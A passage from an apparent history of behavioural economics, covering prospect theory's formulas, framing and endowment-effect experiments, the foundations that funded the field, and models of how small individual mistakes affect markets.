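Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 is the estimate of loss aversion, the extra weight people give to a loss compared with a gain of the same size.

The weight that a person gives to a probability p of winning is

w(p) = p^0.61 / [p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61]^(1/0.61)

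and for losses 0.69 takes the place of 0.61. If the number were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With 0.61, a 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 5.5 per cent, an 80 per cent chance a weight of about 61 per cent, and certainty a weight of exactly 100 per cent.

In the Israeli choices, if the value of 3,000 is set at 1, the value of 4,000 is (4,000/3,000)^0.88, or 1.288. The weight on an 80 per cent chance is 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.78, against 1 for the certain 3,000. The formula therefore predicts that people will take the certain money.

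In the other choice, the weight on a 20 per cent chance is 0.261, which makes the chance of 4,000 worth 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.34. The weight on a 25 per cent chance is 0.291, so the chance of 3,000 is worth 0.29. This time people should choose the chance of 4,000, as most did.

The probability falls by a fifth in both cases, but the weight drops by 39 per cent when the probability falls from 100 to 80 per cent and by only 10 per cent when it falls from 25 to 20 per cent. That difference produces the reversal. Numbers fitted to American students' choices in dollars also fit the earlier choices of Israelis, which is some evidence for the theory, though Tversky and Kahneman already knew the pattern when they chose the shape of the function.

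The theory also explained why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, a question Friedman and Savage had raised. The median student in the 1992 experiment valued a 1 per cent chance of $200, worth $2 on average, at $10, and would have paid $8 to escape a 5 per cent chance of losing $100, an average loss of $5. When the probabilities were high, the students became cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed all four tendencies.

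The original version of prospect theory had a flaw that economists found hard to accept. A ticket with a 5 per cent chance of $100 and a separate 5 per cent chance of $99 is plainly worse than a ticket with a 10 per cent chance of $100. But a 5 per cent chance has a weight of 0.132 and a 10 per cent chance only 0.186, so the two small chances together make the worse ticket worth about 40 per cent more. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky avoided this by assuming that people discard plainly inferior options before they start weighing.

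By 1992 they had a better solution, adapted from the work of the economist John Quiggin. The $100 prize still has a weight of 0.132, but the weight of the $99 prize is only the difference between the weights for a 10 and a 5 per cent chance of winning something, which is 0.186 − 0.132, or about 0.055. The worse ticket is then worth slightly less, as it should be. When a gamble has only one prize, as in the Israeli choices above, the old and new methods give the same answer.

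With the 1992 numbers, the formula correctly predicts what most people chose when Kahneman and Tversky tried Allais's problem with modest sums in 1979. Eighty-two per cent preferred a certain 2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but 83 per cent preferred a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. With Allais's original millions, however, the formula makes the gamble worth about 1.5 times the certain 100 million, so it wrongly predicts that people will gamble. The 1992 numbers came from students choosing among prizes of up to $400, and a value function that is nearly straight over that range is probably a poor guide to fortunes.

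### The same choice in other words

If people judge gains and losses from a reference point, describing a problem differently may move that point and change their choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 people, 72 per cent chose the first programme.

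Another 155 people read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. This time 78 per cent chose the gamble. People are cautious when the outcomes are described as lives saved, which are gains, but take a risk to avoid them when they are described as deaths, which are losses.

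In another problem, most people made a pair of choices that was plainly worse than the alternative. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions at once. In one, 84 per cent preferred a certain gain of $240 to a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, 87 per cent preferred a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. The 73 per cent who gave both popular answers had in effect chosen a 25 per cent chance of gaining $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers, which only 3 per cent gave together, offer a 25 per cent chance of gaining $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is better in every event.

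When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to 86 other people, all of them picked the better combination. Savage had told Samuelson that any sane person would avoid the inferior option, and people did when they could compare the combinations directly. But most chose the inferior option when they had to add up the outcomes themselves.

### Wine and coffee mugs

Loss aversion was hard to explain with economists' usual account of caution, in which an extra dollar is worth less to people the more they have. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 students how much they would need to win to accept an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202. Under Cramer's rule, in which the value of money grows as its square root, someone who owns $50,000 should accept the bet if she could win about $100.10, because $100 is so small a part of her wealth that an extra dollar is worth almost the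 same to her whether she wins or loses.

Thaler saw that loss aversion might affect ordinary purchases as well as gambles. His 1980 article *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice*, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the first outline of his programme, described a man who had bought good wine for about $5 a bottle. Some years later he refused to sell it for $100 a bottle, though he had never paid more than $35 for one. Thaler used the term "endowment effect" for asking more to give up something than one would pay to get it. In the rational-actor model, the wine is worth about the same to the man whether he is buying or selling it, provided the sums are too small to change how rich he feels.

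Thaler also asked people how much they would pay to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death, and how much they would want for accepting the same risk. Typical answers were $200 and $10,000. The questions were hypothetical, and a sceptic could attribute the gap to bargaining habits, since sellers learn to ask high and buyers to bid low. A sceptic could also expect the gap to shrink if people traded for real and had some practice.

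Both objections shaped the design of the experiments that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) reported in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. (According to the Coase theorem, if people can bargain without cost, goods end up with the same owners whoever has them at the start.) The researchers began by having 44 Cornell students trade tokens, using a method that the experimental economist Vernon Smith had developed. Students could redeem each token they held at the end for a stated sum, which differed from student to student. The students understood the market well, making 12, 11 and 10 trades in rounds where the model predicted 11.

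The researchers then gave half of the students a Cornell coffee mug, which cost $6 in the campus bookshop, and ran a market with the same rules. Because they handed out the mugs at random, the model again predicted that about half of them, 11, would be sold to students who valued them more. The students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades over four rounds. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. Any difficulty or confusion in trading should have reduced the trade in tokens too.

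Students might have been trying to influence the price with their answers, so in another version Kahneman and colleagues told 59 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada that the price would be drawn at random. The median seller still asked $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

Kahneman and colleagues also tested whether the gap between buying and selling prices came from buyers' reluctance to part with money or owners' reluctance to part with mugs. They divided 77 students into sellers, buyers and "choosers", who had no mug but could pick either a mug or cash at each price. Choosers and sellers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either a mug or the money. Yet the median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up mugs they had owned for only a few minutes.

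The effect also appeared without any money. Knetsch gave one class mugs and offered to swap them for Swiss chocolate bars, and 89 per cent of the students kept their mugs. In a class that received chocolate and could swap it for mugs, only 10 per cent did. A third class chose between the two, and 56 per cent took the mug.

The evidence on whether practice removes the effect was less clear than Kahneman and colleagues suggested. They saw no systematic learning across repeated rounds, and there was none in the Cornell market. But in one experiment with 74 students, the ratio of sellers' to buyers' values fell from 3.8 to 1.8 over five rounds, and the number of trades rose from 6 to 8, compared with a predicted 18.5. Five classroom rounds are also few compared with a career in a market, and economists later found a much weaker effect among experienced traders.

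### Why this critique persuaded economists

According to Harvard Magazine's *The Marketplace of Perceptions*, many economists were very unhappy when Simon won the Nobel prize in 1978. A year later, Grether and Plott published their experiments on preference reversals in the *American Economic Review*, and Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in *Econometrica*, the leading journal of mathematical economics. Kahneman later wrote that they chose *Econometrica* because it had published the best earlier papers on decisions, not to influence economists.

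The psychologists got a hearing partly because they tested people against the economists' own rules. Simon's house seller breaks no axiom when she accepts a good enough offer, and an economist can always say that she found further search too costly. But no hidden cost can explain why someone prefers a certain 3,000 to a chance of 4,000, then prefers the chance of 4,000 when both probabilities are cut to a quarter.

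The direction of the mistakes also mattered. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, many economists readily accepted that rationality had bounds as long as the errors were random, because they could add an error term to the equation. This defence fails when 80 per cent of people prefer a guaranteed sum, or when nearly all mug owners value their mugs more highly than people without one do.

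Neither point explains the timing, because Allais had met both conditions in 1953. His problem led people to break an axiom, and they tended to break it in the same way, but he had no simple formula that other economists could use. Simon had a model but few controlled tests against an exact standard, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had a test but no general model. Kahneman and Tversky supplied both. Their formula still adds up weighted values, so an economist trained in expected utility could learn it quickly, and it gives a definite prediction for a gamble that nobody has tried. This partly met Friedman's demand for a rival hypothesis, though prospect theory covered only choices under risk.

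Confirmation by hostile economists probably helped too. Chicago economists might have dismissed any number of replications by psychologists, but Grether and Plott had paid their subjects, recruited economics students and expected the effect to vanish, and they still found it. By 1992 Tversky and Kahneman could write that there was general agreement that expected utility theory did not adequately describe individual choice. Economists could accept this and still doubt that such mistakes affected prices or markets.

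Prospect theory was also incomplete. An economist needs a reference point to use it, just as he needs an aspiration level to use Simon's model, but Tversky and Kahneman admitted in 1992 that they had no formal theory of how people frame a problem. This rarely matters in a laboratory, because people start from whatever the experimenter has just given them. But someone selling a house might judge an offer against the price she paid, last year's valuation or what her neighbour got, and the formula gives a different answer for each.

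## How did a list of anomalies become a field within economics?

As a young, untenured professor, Thaler kept a list of things people do that the rational-actor model rules out. One entry was that people are keener to go to a game if they paid a lot for the ticket, although the money is gone either way. In his Nobel lecture, published by Chicago Booth, Thaler recalled that he bored friends with new examples but had no idea how to use them, because a pile of anecdotes was not enough for a paper.

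At a conference in 1976 Thaler met Baruch Fischhoff, a decision-making researcher who had worked with Kahneman and Tversky in Israel and told him to read their work. Thaler finished *Judgment under Uncertainty* in half an hour. His list of anomalies had lacked a reason to expect people's mistakes to run in the same direction, and the paper supplied one.

Kahneman was due to spend 1977–78 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) at Stanford, while Tversky visited the university's psychology department. Thaler persuaded the health economist Victor Fuchs, who ran an economics research office nearby, to find him a post for the year. According to a history CASBS later compiled, Thaler and Kahneman took long walks, teaching each other how people in their professions thought and what it took to convince them. By the end of the year Thaler had decided to stake his career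 on the work.

### Wanner's programme

Eric Wanner, a psychologist, found the money for behavioural economics. In the 1970s he edited Harvard University Press's books on cognitive science, with Kahneman and Tversky among his advisers, and in 1982 he joined the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York philanthropy. He wanted to bring psychologists and economists together and, at a conference in Rochester, asked Kahneman and Tversky how a foundation could help.

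In a reply that the Russell Sage Foundation reprints in its account of these years, Kahneman told Wanner he did not think it "possible to spend a lot of money honestly" on such a project. He thought it futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and advised Wanner to support economists who were willing to be influenced.

The Sloan Foundation's first grant for behavioural economics, in 1983, paid for Thaler to spend a year with Kahneman, who was then teaching at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. Jack Knetsch, later their co-author on the coffee-mug experiments, worked nearby at Simon Fraser University. Thaler has said that behavioural economics "really crystallized" in his mind that year.

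The programme formally began in 1984. Two years later Wanner became president of the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science research, and the foundation joined Sloan in supporting the work. Sloan withdrew in 1989. By 2011 Russell Sage had spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics, or about $330,000 a year. Colin Camerer, an economist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), called it "dollar for dollar" the best investment any foundation had made in social science. As an early member of the programme he is hardly a neutral judge, but the sum is small for a field that went on to win Nobel prizes.

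### Chicago, 1985

The programme's first public test was a conference on the behavioural foundations of economic theory that Robin Hogarth and Melvin Reder organised at the University of Chicago. The Russell Sage Foundation dates it to June 1986, but Wanner remembered 1985, which fits better with the papers' publication in October 1986. Wanner told the historian Floris Heukelom that the finance economists, among them Merton Miller of Chicago, were "out to kill" the newcomers. He called some of their papers brutal and thought they were trying to laugh behavioural finance out of existence.

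Kenneth Arrow, who had won the Nobel prize for his work on how all the markets in an economy can balance at once, sided with the critics. Zeckhauser (1986) reports in *Comments* that Arrow argued economists' theories required people to gather information and compute beyond human limits. He added that rationality often fails to determine what will happen. When people can't trade in advance against every contingency, a range of outcomes is consistent with everyone choosing rationally. Rationality also fails to explain much of the trading on stock markets. If someone offers to sell a share only because of something she knows, a rational buyer should wonder what it is and decline.

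Robert Lucas, who had helped make rational expectations central to macroeconomics, defended the rational model by limiting its scope. He used animal experiments and history to distinguish questions that economists should answer with rational models from those where they did not need to insist on them.

Richard Zeckhauser, a Harvard economist who placed himself among the moderates, commented on both. He did not expect either side to win within three generations, because each could choose examples that favoured it. Tversky could produce a laboratory counterexample to any principle of rational choice. Gary Becker could find a rational explanation for any puzzle in a real market, such as why hardware stores don't raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. Zeckhauser called this a "turf battle" rather than the kind of struggle between paradigms that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn had described.

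Zeckhauser put a harder question to the behavioural side when he asked how much their findings mattered. Optical illusions reveal something about the brain but seldom mislead people outside the laboratory, and the same might be true of irrational choices. He proposed to judge a mistake by multiplying how often people make it by how much it costs them. By that test, wasting $5 every week for 40 years, a total of $10,400, matters more than wasting $1,000 once in a lifetime. He thought the behaviouralists had "only begun" to show that their results were important, and singled out the conference paper by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler as a good attempt.

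Zeckhauser also noticed, with some discomfort, that people tended to take sides according to their politics. If consumers do not choose rationally, the theorems showing that markets use resources efficiently no longer hold, and the case for government intervention looks stronger. Thaler has said that he "deliberately stayed away from policy issues" for years so that economists would regard behavioural economics as a science rather than a political cause.

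### Anomalies

The exchange at Chicago prompted Thaler to start a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which the American Economic Association launched in 1987. Fourteen columns appeared by 1991, and a few more followed from the mid-1990s. Because the journal was meant for economists in every field, the column regularly brought the work of a small group to the whole profession.

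The term "anomalies" evokes Kuhn's account of science, in which scientists work within a paradigm until they have found so many anomalies that a rival paradigm displaces it. Truc (2022) argues in *Becoming paradigmatic* that Thaler used this account in the 1980s to present behavioural economics as the rival paradigm, and continued to do so into the 2010s despite other economists' objections.

According to Svorenčík and Truc, a typical column reported experiments whose results contradicted the rational-actor model, then offered a different utility formula that fit them. In 2001 Thaler wrote a column on risk aversion with Matthew Rabin, then an economist at Berkeley, that drew on an article by Rabin.

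If a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was, expected utility theory implies that she would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,700 or winning a billion. In the theory, she refuses the first bet because the $110 she might win is worth less to her than the $100 she might lose. A dollar at the top of that $210 range must then be worth less than 100/110, or 91 per cent, of a dollar at the bottom. Since she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, an extra dollar loses at least 9 per cent of its value to her with every further $210 she acquires. Once she is $2,100 richer, it is worth less than 39 per cent of what a dollar is worth to her now, and once she is $21,000 richer, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent. Even a huge gain therefore adds very little, while each further dollar she loses is worth more to her than the last.

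Many people would refuse the first bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the second. Expected utility theory cannot explain caution about small sums without predicting absurd caution about large ones. Loss aversion avoids this problem because the extra weight on a loss does not depend on the person's wealth.

### Vernon Smith and the experimenters

Wanner's programme included experimental economists as well as psychologists, and Vernon Smith was an early member. In February 1988 a working group from the two camps met for two days at Caltech, hoping to find out whether the anomalies would survive in a market. The group did not meet again. Svorenčík (2016), in *The Sidney Siegel Tradition*, calls this hope naive because the two sides disagreed too deeply about how to run an experiment.

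The experimental economists insisted on paying people according to their decisions and never deceiving them. They traced the payment rule to Sidney Siegel, a psychologist who had worked on economic problems in the 1950s. Kahneman and Tversky had come to rely largely on questionnaires about hypothetical choices.

The two camps also wanted to explain different things, as the Cornell markets for tokens and mugs illustrate. Smith was interested in how a market's rules lead traders to the outcome that theory predicts, as happened with the tokens, while Thaler cared about the mugs, for which the prediction failed. The two results are compatible, but each camp built its research on one of them.

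Experimental and behavioural economists had never been so sharply divided in Germany. Reinhard Selten, who won the Nobel prize in 1994 for his work on game theory, read Simon in the 1950s, lost faith in the assumption of full rationality and began running market experiments in 1958. His students spread through European universities in the 1990s. By then experimenters in Europe and America were studying fairness and cooperation, like behavioural economists, and some of them, such as Ernst Fehr in Zurich, became leaders of behavioural economics.

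### Simon leaves

In 1984 the Sloan Foundation set out to support both Simon's approach and the study of anomalies in the manner of Kahneman and Tversky. Svorenčík and Truc report that the study of anomalies had become dominant by 1985, and Simon left in 1985–86.

Simon still wanted economists to replace the rational-actor model rather than amend its formula. In *Rationality in Psychology and Economics*, his paper for the Chicago conference, he insisted again that economists must distinguish the real world from a person's perception of it (Simon, 1986). He also reminded the newcomers that behavioural economics was "no new thing" and that the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall could have claimed the label.

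Others were still using the label "behavioural economics". In 1982 Simon, Thaler, the economist George Akerlof and many others founded the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics, a broad group with many Europeans. In a survey that its journal published in 1984, members disagreed over whether to "chip away at mainstream" economics or add to it, whether to call themselves behavioural economists, and whether they needed their own journals.

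Wanner's circle settled these questions by sending its work to the leading general journals. Kahneman and Thaler never published in the society's journal. The society suspended its activities in 1988, and none of the programme's well-known members took part when others revived it in 1992. Behavioural economists later became more willing to claim Simon as an ancestor. Heukelom's doctoral thesis, *Kahneman and Tversky and the making of behavioral economics*, dates this claim to the 2000s and finds the field still firmly attached to Kahneman and Tversky's framework.

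### Camps, jobs and a name

Russell Sage closed the programme in 1992. Wanner wrote to its participants that they had mainly demonstrated exceptions to the standard models, though they had also begun to develop a few explanations. He had asked them what practical problems the work might help to solve, and they disagreed. Some pointed out that governments already relied on behavioural arguments when they forced people to save for old age. Others thought any recommendation was premature until economists knew how individual mistakes affect markets.

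The trustees left the choice of problems to the researchers. They replaced the programme with a smaller body, the Behavioral Economics Roundtable, which they funded to work out what the findings meant for policy. Svorenčík and Truc credit the Roundtable with holding a young community together, but add that it also acted as a gatekeeper.

The foundation's most effective spending may have been on a summer camp that Kahneman proposed. Every second year from 1994, about 30 doctoral students and junior academics spent two weeks learning from the field's leading researchers. Most universities did not teach behavioural economics then, so interested students had few other places to learn it.

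The camp's attendees included David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who became professors at Harvard, and Terrance Odean, who went to Berkeley. Thaler moved in 1995 to Chicago's business school, where Miller had spent most of his career. These appointments mattered even though the camp was small, because professors in leading departments choose what to teach doctoral students and which of them to recommend for jobs. A few hires can therefore bring a subject into mainstream economics.

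In 1997–98 Camerer, Rabin, Thaler, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, who combined economics with psychology, worked together at CASBS. They met weekly to discuss drafts and invited 13 outside speakers. Camerer wrote 300 pages of a book on how people actually play strategic games, and Rabin drafted his article on caution. According to Camerer, there were enough good papers to teach a doctoral course by 1998 or 2000, but this had been much less true in 1994.

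The group also settled on a name. *Building and Defining Behavioral Economics* (Heukelom, 2011) quotes an email in which Loewenstein recalled proposing "psychological economics", while Thaler held out for "behavioral economics". Loewenstein came to think Thaler's name was catchier, though it invites confusion with behaviourism. He dated the meeting to 1994, but also to the year the five spent together at CASBS, which was 1997–98. Katona had used the name "behavioral economics" half a century earlier.

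Kahneman shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics with Smith, though their research programmes had parted in 1988. Tversky had died in 1996, and the prize is not awarded posthumously. Robert Shiller, who like Thaler belonged to Wanner's circle, shared the 2013 prize for work on asset prices, and Thaler won alone in 2017. Behavioural economics got its own code in the system economists use to classify their articles only in 2008.

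### Why it succeeded

Historians and participants explain this success differently. Heukelom (2012), in *A Sense of Mission*, gives much of the credit to the programme, though not to its money, which he calls relatively modest. He argues that Wanner followed a common practice among American foundations by choosing a few people and supporting them until they succeeded, and that Wanner's careful management gave them a shared sense of purpose. Heukelom worked from the foundations' archives and the papers of Sloan's president, and interviewed Wanner twice. These are good sources for what Wanner intended, but they can't show how the group would have fared without him, and Wanner had an interest in being seen as important to its success. Prospect theory and Thaler's first article were also in print before Sloan paid for anything, so the programme can explain how the ideas spread but not how they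 originated.

Heukelom finds another reason in the ideas themselves. In *Three explanations for the Kahneman-Tversky programme of the 1970s*, he argues that the two psychologists offered economists a friendly criticism. They accepted expected utility as a correct account of how people ought to choose and disputed only that people choose that way. An economist could therefore accept all their experimental results and keep the theory as a standard of good decisions. Heukelom also credits their examples, which worked on readers as well as on subjects, since anyone who reads the disease problem can feel drawn to both answers.

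What happened to the earlier critics supports him. Simon rejected maximising both as a standard of rationality and as a description of behaviour, and economists neglected his work. The economist James Tobin thought that Katona had alienated the profession with his "disdain" for models in which people maximise. But Simon and Katona also lacked cheap, repeatable experiments, and two failures are too few to tell which difference was decisive.

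Truc focuses on strategy, arguing that Thaler's story of a failing paradigm made scattered anomalies into one narrative, encouraged others to imitate the work and gave the group an "us versus them" identity. This account is in tension with the idea of a friendly criticism, but both may be true, since Thaler could be combative about economists while offering them formulas they found familiar. But Thaler (2016) himself called it a misreading to see a revolution in work that returned economics to the methods of Adam Smith and John Maynard Keynes.

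Truc also uses evidence from publications. In *The Disciplinary Mobility of Core Behavioral Economists* (2025) he follows eight leading figures and finds that the psychologists moved towards the core of economics, while some of the economists later moved away from it. Kahneman and Tversky placed most of their economics articles of the 1980s in top general journals. These records establish what the group did, but they are weaker as an explanation of its success, because publishing in leading journals is a large part of that success and the group still had to persuade editors to accept its articles.

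The participants mostly think they won because they had better evidence. When asked for his biggest discovery, Thaler named the work of Kahneman and Tversky. A committee of the US National Academies (2023) similarly credits behavioural economists with combining models that started from the rational-actor model with data from outside the laboratory, such as data on savings and financial markets. These results are easier to check than a sense of mission.

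Evidence alone cannot explain the timing, since Allais had good evidence in 1953. By the 1980s the audience had changed. In *The experimental turn in economics*, Svorenčík (2015) concludes that economists generally came to accept laboratory data at the end of the 1980s, largely because of experimenters who did not consider themselves behavioural economists. Sent adds that Simon had attacked a confident discipline, whereas Kahneman and Tversky reached one whose theories of general equilibrium and rational expectations were in trouble. Wanner's circle decided during the 1980s that more anomalies would not persuade economists without rival models, and put part of the programme's money into building some.

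## Do individual mistakes matter once markets add them up?

By the mid-1980s an economist could accept all of Kahneman and Tversky's results and still regard them as a small correction to the rational-actor model. People have good reason to avoid expensive mistakes, the argument went, so each mistake they keep making must cost them little, and its effect on prices and output must therefore be small too. In 1985 three pairs of economists examined this last inference in the *American Economic Review*.

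### A cheap mistake with a large effect

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, both at Berkeley, argued in *Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?* (1985) that small mistakes can significantly change economic equilibria. They called behaviour near-rational when a person loses very little by departing from the optimum. Their argument depends on the distinction between first-order and second-order effects. A first-order effect is proportional to the size of the mistake and a second-order effect to its square, so halving the mistake halves the first and cuts the second to a quarter.

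Take a monopolist who can sell q = 2 − p units at price p and has no costs. Her profit is

p(2 − p) = 2p − p²

which is highest at a price of 1, where she sells one unit and earns 1. If she charges 1 + e instead, she sells 1 − e units and earns

(1 + e)(1 − e) = 1 − e²

At a price 5 per cent too high, e is 0.05 and she loses 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent of her profit. She may never notice. But her output has fallen by 5 per cent, and her customers have lost much more than she has. The total surplus, meaning what the goods are worth to buyers less what they cost to make, is

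2q − q²/2

This is 1.5 when she sells one unit and about 1.449 when she sells 0.95, a fall of about 3.4 per cent. The total loss is e + e²/2, about 20 times the monopolist's own. If she halves her mistake to 2.5 per cent, her own loss falls by three-quarters, but the total loss only halves, to about 1.7 per cent.

Profit barely changes near the best price for the same reason that the ground is nearly level at the top of a hill. But a price of 1 is best only for the seller. Her customers would gain from any reduction and lose from any increase, so a small change in price has a first-order effect on them.

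The loss of surplus is large only if price already exceeds cost before anyone makes a mistake. Suppose competition had pushed the price down to cost, which here is zero. Total surplus would then be at its maximum of 2, and a price of 0.05 would reduce it by less than 0.1 per cent. Output would still fall by 2.5 per cent, so even in a competitive market a mistake that costs little can have a first-order effect on output. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations*, which applies Akerlof and Yellen's idea to a competitive economy, makes a similar point about booms and slumps. In a fully classical economy, a rise in demand raises prices but not output. If some firms instead respond by hiring and producing more, at very little loss to themselves, output rises and falls with demand.

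To matter in aggregate, the mistakes also have to run in the same direction. If half of all monopolists charge 5 per cent too much and half charge 5 per cent too little, average output does not change and total surplus falls by less than 0.1 per cent. Akerlof and Yellen found that mistakes run in the same direction when prices and wages are slow to change. Suppose the money supply falls by 5 per cent and every seller should cut her price by 5 per cent. A seller who does nothing loses less than 0.3 per cent of her profit, but all the sellers who do nothing charge too much and sell about 5 per cent less. In a second 1985 article, Akerlof and Yellen built a model of the business cycle in which a cut in the money supply causes a recession for this reason.

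Zeckhauser had proposed judging a mistake by how often people make it and how much it costs them. By that test, the monopolist's mistake hardly counts. But her loss measures only her incentive to correct the mistake, and a mistake she has little incentive to correct is likely to last.

Akerlof and Yellen proved that mistakes that lose a firm little can cause large losses for society, but they did not show that actual firms make such mistakes. Their argument also applies only to small errors. A monopolist who charges 50 per cent too much loses a quarter of her profit and has a strong reason to find out why.

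### Whether rational people offset the others or follow them

The effect of a mistake also depends on how everyone else responds to it. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied markets in which some people forecast perfectly and others do not. The main idea fits into one pricing rule:

my price = a + b × average price

Suppose a shock changes a so that every price would move from 1 to 2 if everybody responded. Twenty per cent of sellers fail to respond and leave their price at 1. The others follow the rule perfectly and know that some sellers have not moved.

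If b is 0.9, each seller wants to stay close to the average. The shock raises a from 0.1 to 0.2, because 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 2. With P for the new average price,

P = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.9P)

which gives P = 1.29. The average has covered only about 29 per cent of the distance from 1 to 2, although 80 per cent of sellers are fully rational. The same calculation with other values of b gives very different results.

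| b | New average price | Share of the full move | Price set by the rational sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 29 per cent | 1.36 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 80 per cent | 2.00 |
| −0.9 | 1.88 | 88 per cent | 2.10 |

When b is positive, economists call the sellers' decisions strategic complements, because a higher price from others makes each seller want a higher price too. A shop that raises its prices while its rivals do not will lose customers, so a rational shopkeeper who expects her rivals to be slow should be slow herself. Her caution gives the other rational shopkeepers more reason to wait. In the example the rational sellers cover only 36 per cent of the distance, and an observer might easily conclude from their prices that they had misunderstood the shock.

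When b is negative, the decisions are strategic substitutes, and rational people do the opposite of what the others do. In the wheat market described earlier, a farmer who expects others to plant too much also expects the price to fall, so he plants less and partly corrects their mistake. Here b is −1, and if one farmer in five failed to respond to a change in demand, the others would still bring total planting 89 per cent of the way to the level it would reach if everyone responded. Muth's assumption of rational expectations therefore does little harm in a market for wheat, even if a fair number of farmers are bad at forecasting. It does much more harm when macroeconomists apply it to firms that watch each other's prices. Haltiwanger and Waldman returned to this case four years later in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989), where they examined whether sophisticated or naive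 people have the disproportionate influence on such an economy.

Another of their articles, *Rational Expectations in the Aggregate* (1989), deals with the defence that random errors cancel out. Economists often justified rational expectations by saying that people's forecasts are right on average, but they modelled each person's forecast as right. The two assumptions typically lead to systematically different results. Suppose growing wheat is profitable at any price above 45. If every farmer expects 50, they all plant. If half expect 40 and half expect 60, the average forecast is still 50, but only half plant.

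### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran tested this theory in an experiment, reported in *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2001). People played in groups of four as sellers, and each seller's best price rose with the average price of the others. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply to a third of its original level, and everybody knew it. In equilibrium, the average price should have fallen from 18 to 6, leaving real earnings unchanged.

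Some groups saw their possible earnings in real terms. Others saw them in money and had to divide by the price level to find their real value. The second format gave people a chance to show money illusion, which means confusing a sum of money with what it will buy. To measure how much of the effect came from individual confusion alone, Fehr and Tyran had some people play against computers that responded in a known way.

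How earnings were shown made only a small difference when people played against computers, but a large one when they played against each other. In the games among people, prices stayed well above 6 for many rounds when players saw their earnings in money. A seller who fully understood the shock still had to guess whether the other three did. If she expected them to keep their prices up, her best response was to do the same. When Fehr and Tyran increased the money supply instead, prices adjusted much faster, perhaps because higher prices came with higher earnings in money, which players didn't mind.

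In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008), Fehr and Tyran compared groups whose prices were strategic complements with groups whose prices were strategic substitutes. After a similar shock, the groups with substitutes reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly, while the groups with complements took far longer and lost a good deal of money. Much of the difference arose because people in the groups with complements kept expecting high prices.

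These results closely match Haltiwanger and Waldman's theory, and they are hard to attribute to differences in ability, since the players came from the same sort of pool. The results don't show how many real markets have complements as strong as those in the laboratory. Real sellers also have more than three rivals and can hire people to study them.

### When rational traders can correct the price

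A rational minority might also remove other people's mistakes by profiting from them. Thomas Russell and Thaler worked out when this happens in *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets* (1985). Suppose two goods, X and Y, are worth the same, but some people, whom they called quasi-rational, believe that X is better. Rational people know they are equal. The question is whether X and Y will sell for the same price, as they would if everybody were rational.

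They will if several conditions hold at once. Quasi-rational traders must not control too much of the money in the market. Rational traders must be able to sell X short at no cost, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later to return it. Otherwise, rational traders who think X is overpriced can only refuse to buy it, which doesn't stop others from paying too much.

Quasi-rational traders must also be unable to sell short. If they could, they would sell Y short whenever the two prices were equal, because they think X is worth more, and the market would never reach equilibrium. Finally, the truth about X and Y must become known at some date, and the rational traders must be able to hold their positions until then.

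Hardly any market for ordinary goods meets these conditions. Two brands of painkiller may have the same ingredients, yet one costs twice as much because many customers trust the name. A pharmacist who knows they are identical can buy the cheaper one for her own headaches, but she can't profit from the price gap by borrowing a thousand boxes of the expensive brand, selling them and returning the cheaper one in their place. The gap can therefore last as long as the customers' belief does, however well informed she is.

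Firms often gain more from a customer's mistake than from correcting it. Thaler illustrates this with Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier's study of three gyms, where customers could pay $70 a month for unlimited use or $100 for ten visits. Those who paid monthly went 4.3 times a month on average, so each visit cost them more than $16 instead of $10. Members who cancelled had typically gone 2.3 months without a visit. Customers may have chosen the monthly fee hoping it would make them exercise, in which case the choice was not simply an error in arithmetic. Either way, a rival gym would earn less by explaining the cheaper option to them.

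Thaler concludes that markets are more likely to worsen people's biases than to correct them. That is probably too general, because a firm can also make money from a mistake by offering something cheaper. A gym that sold single visits for $12 would undercut the monthly fee for people who seldom go. Its success with them would depend on how many admitted to themselves how seldom they went.

### Card traders

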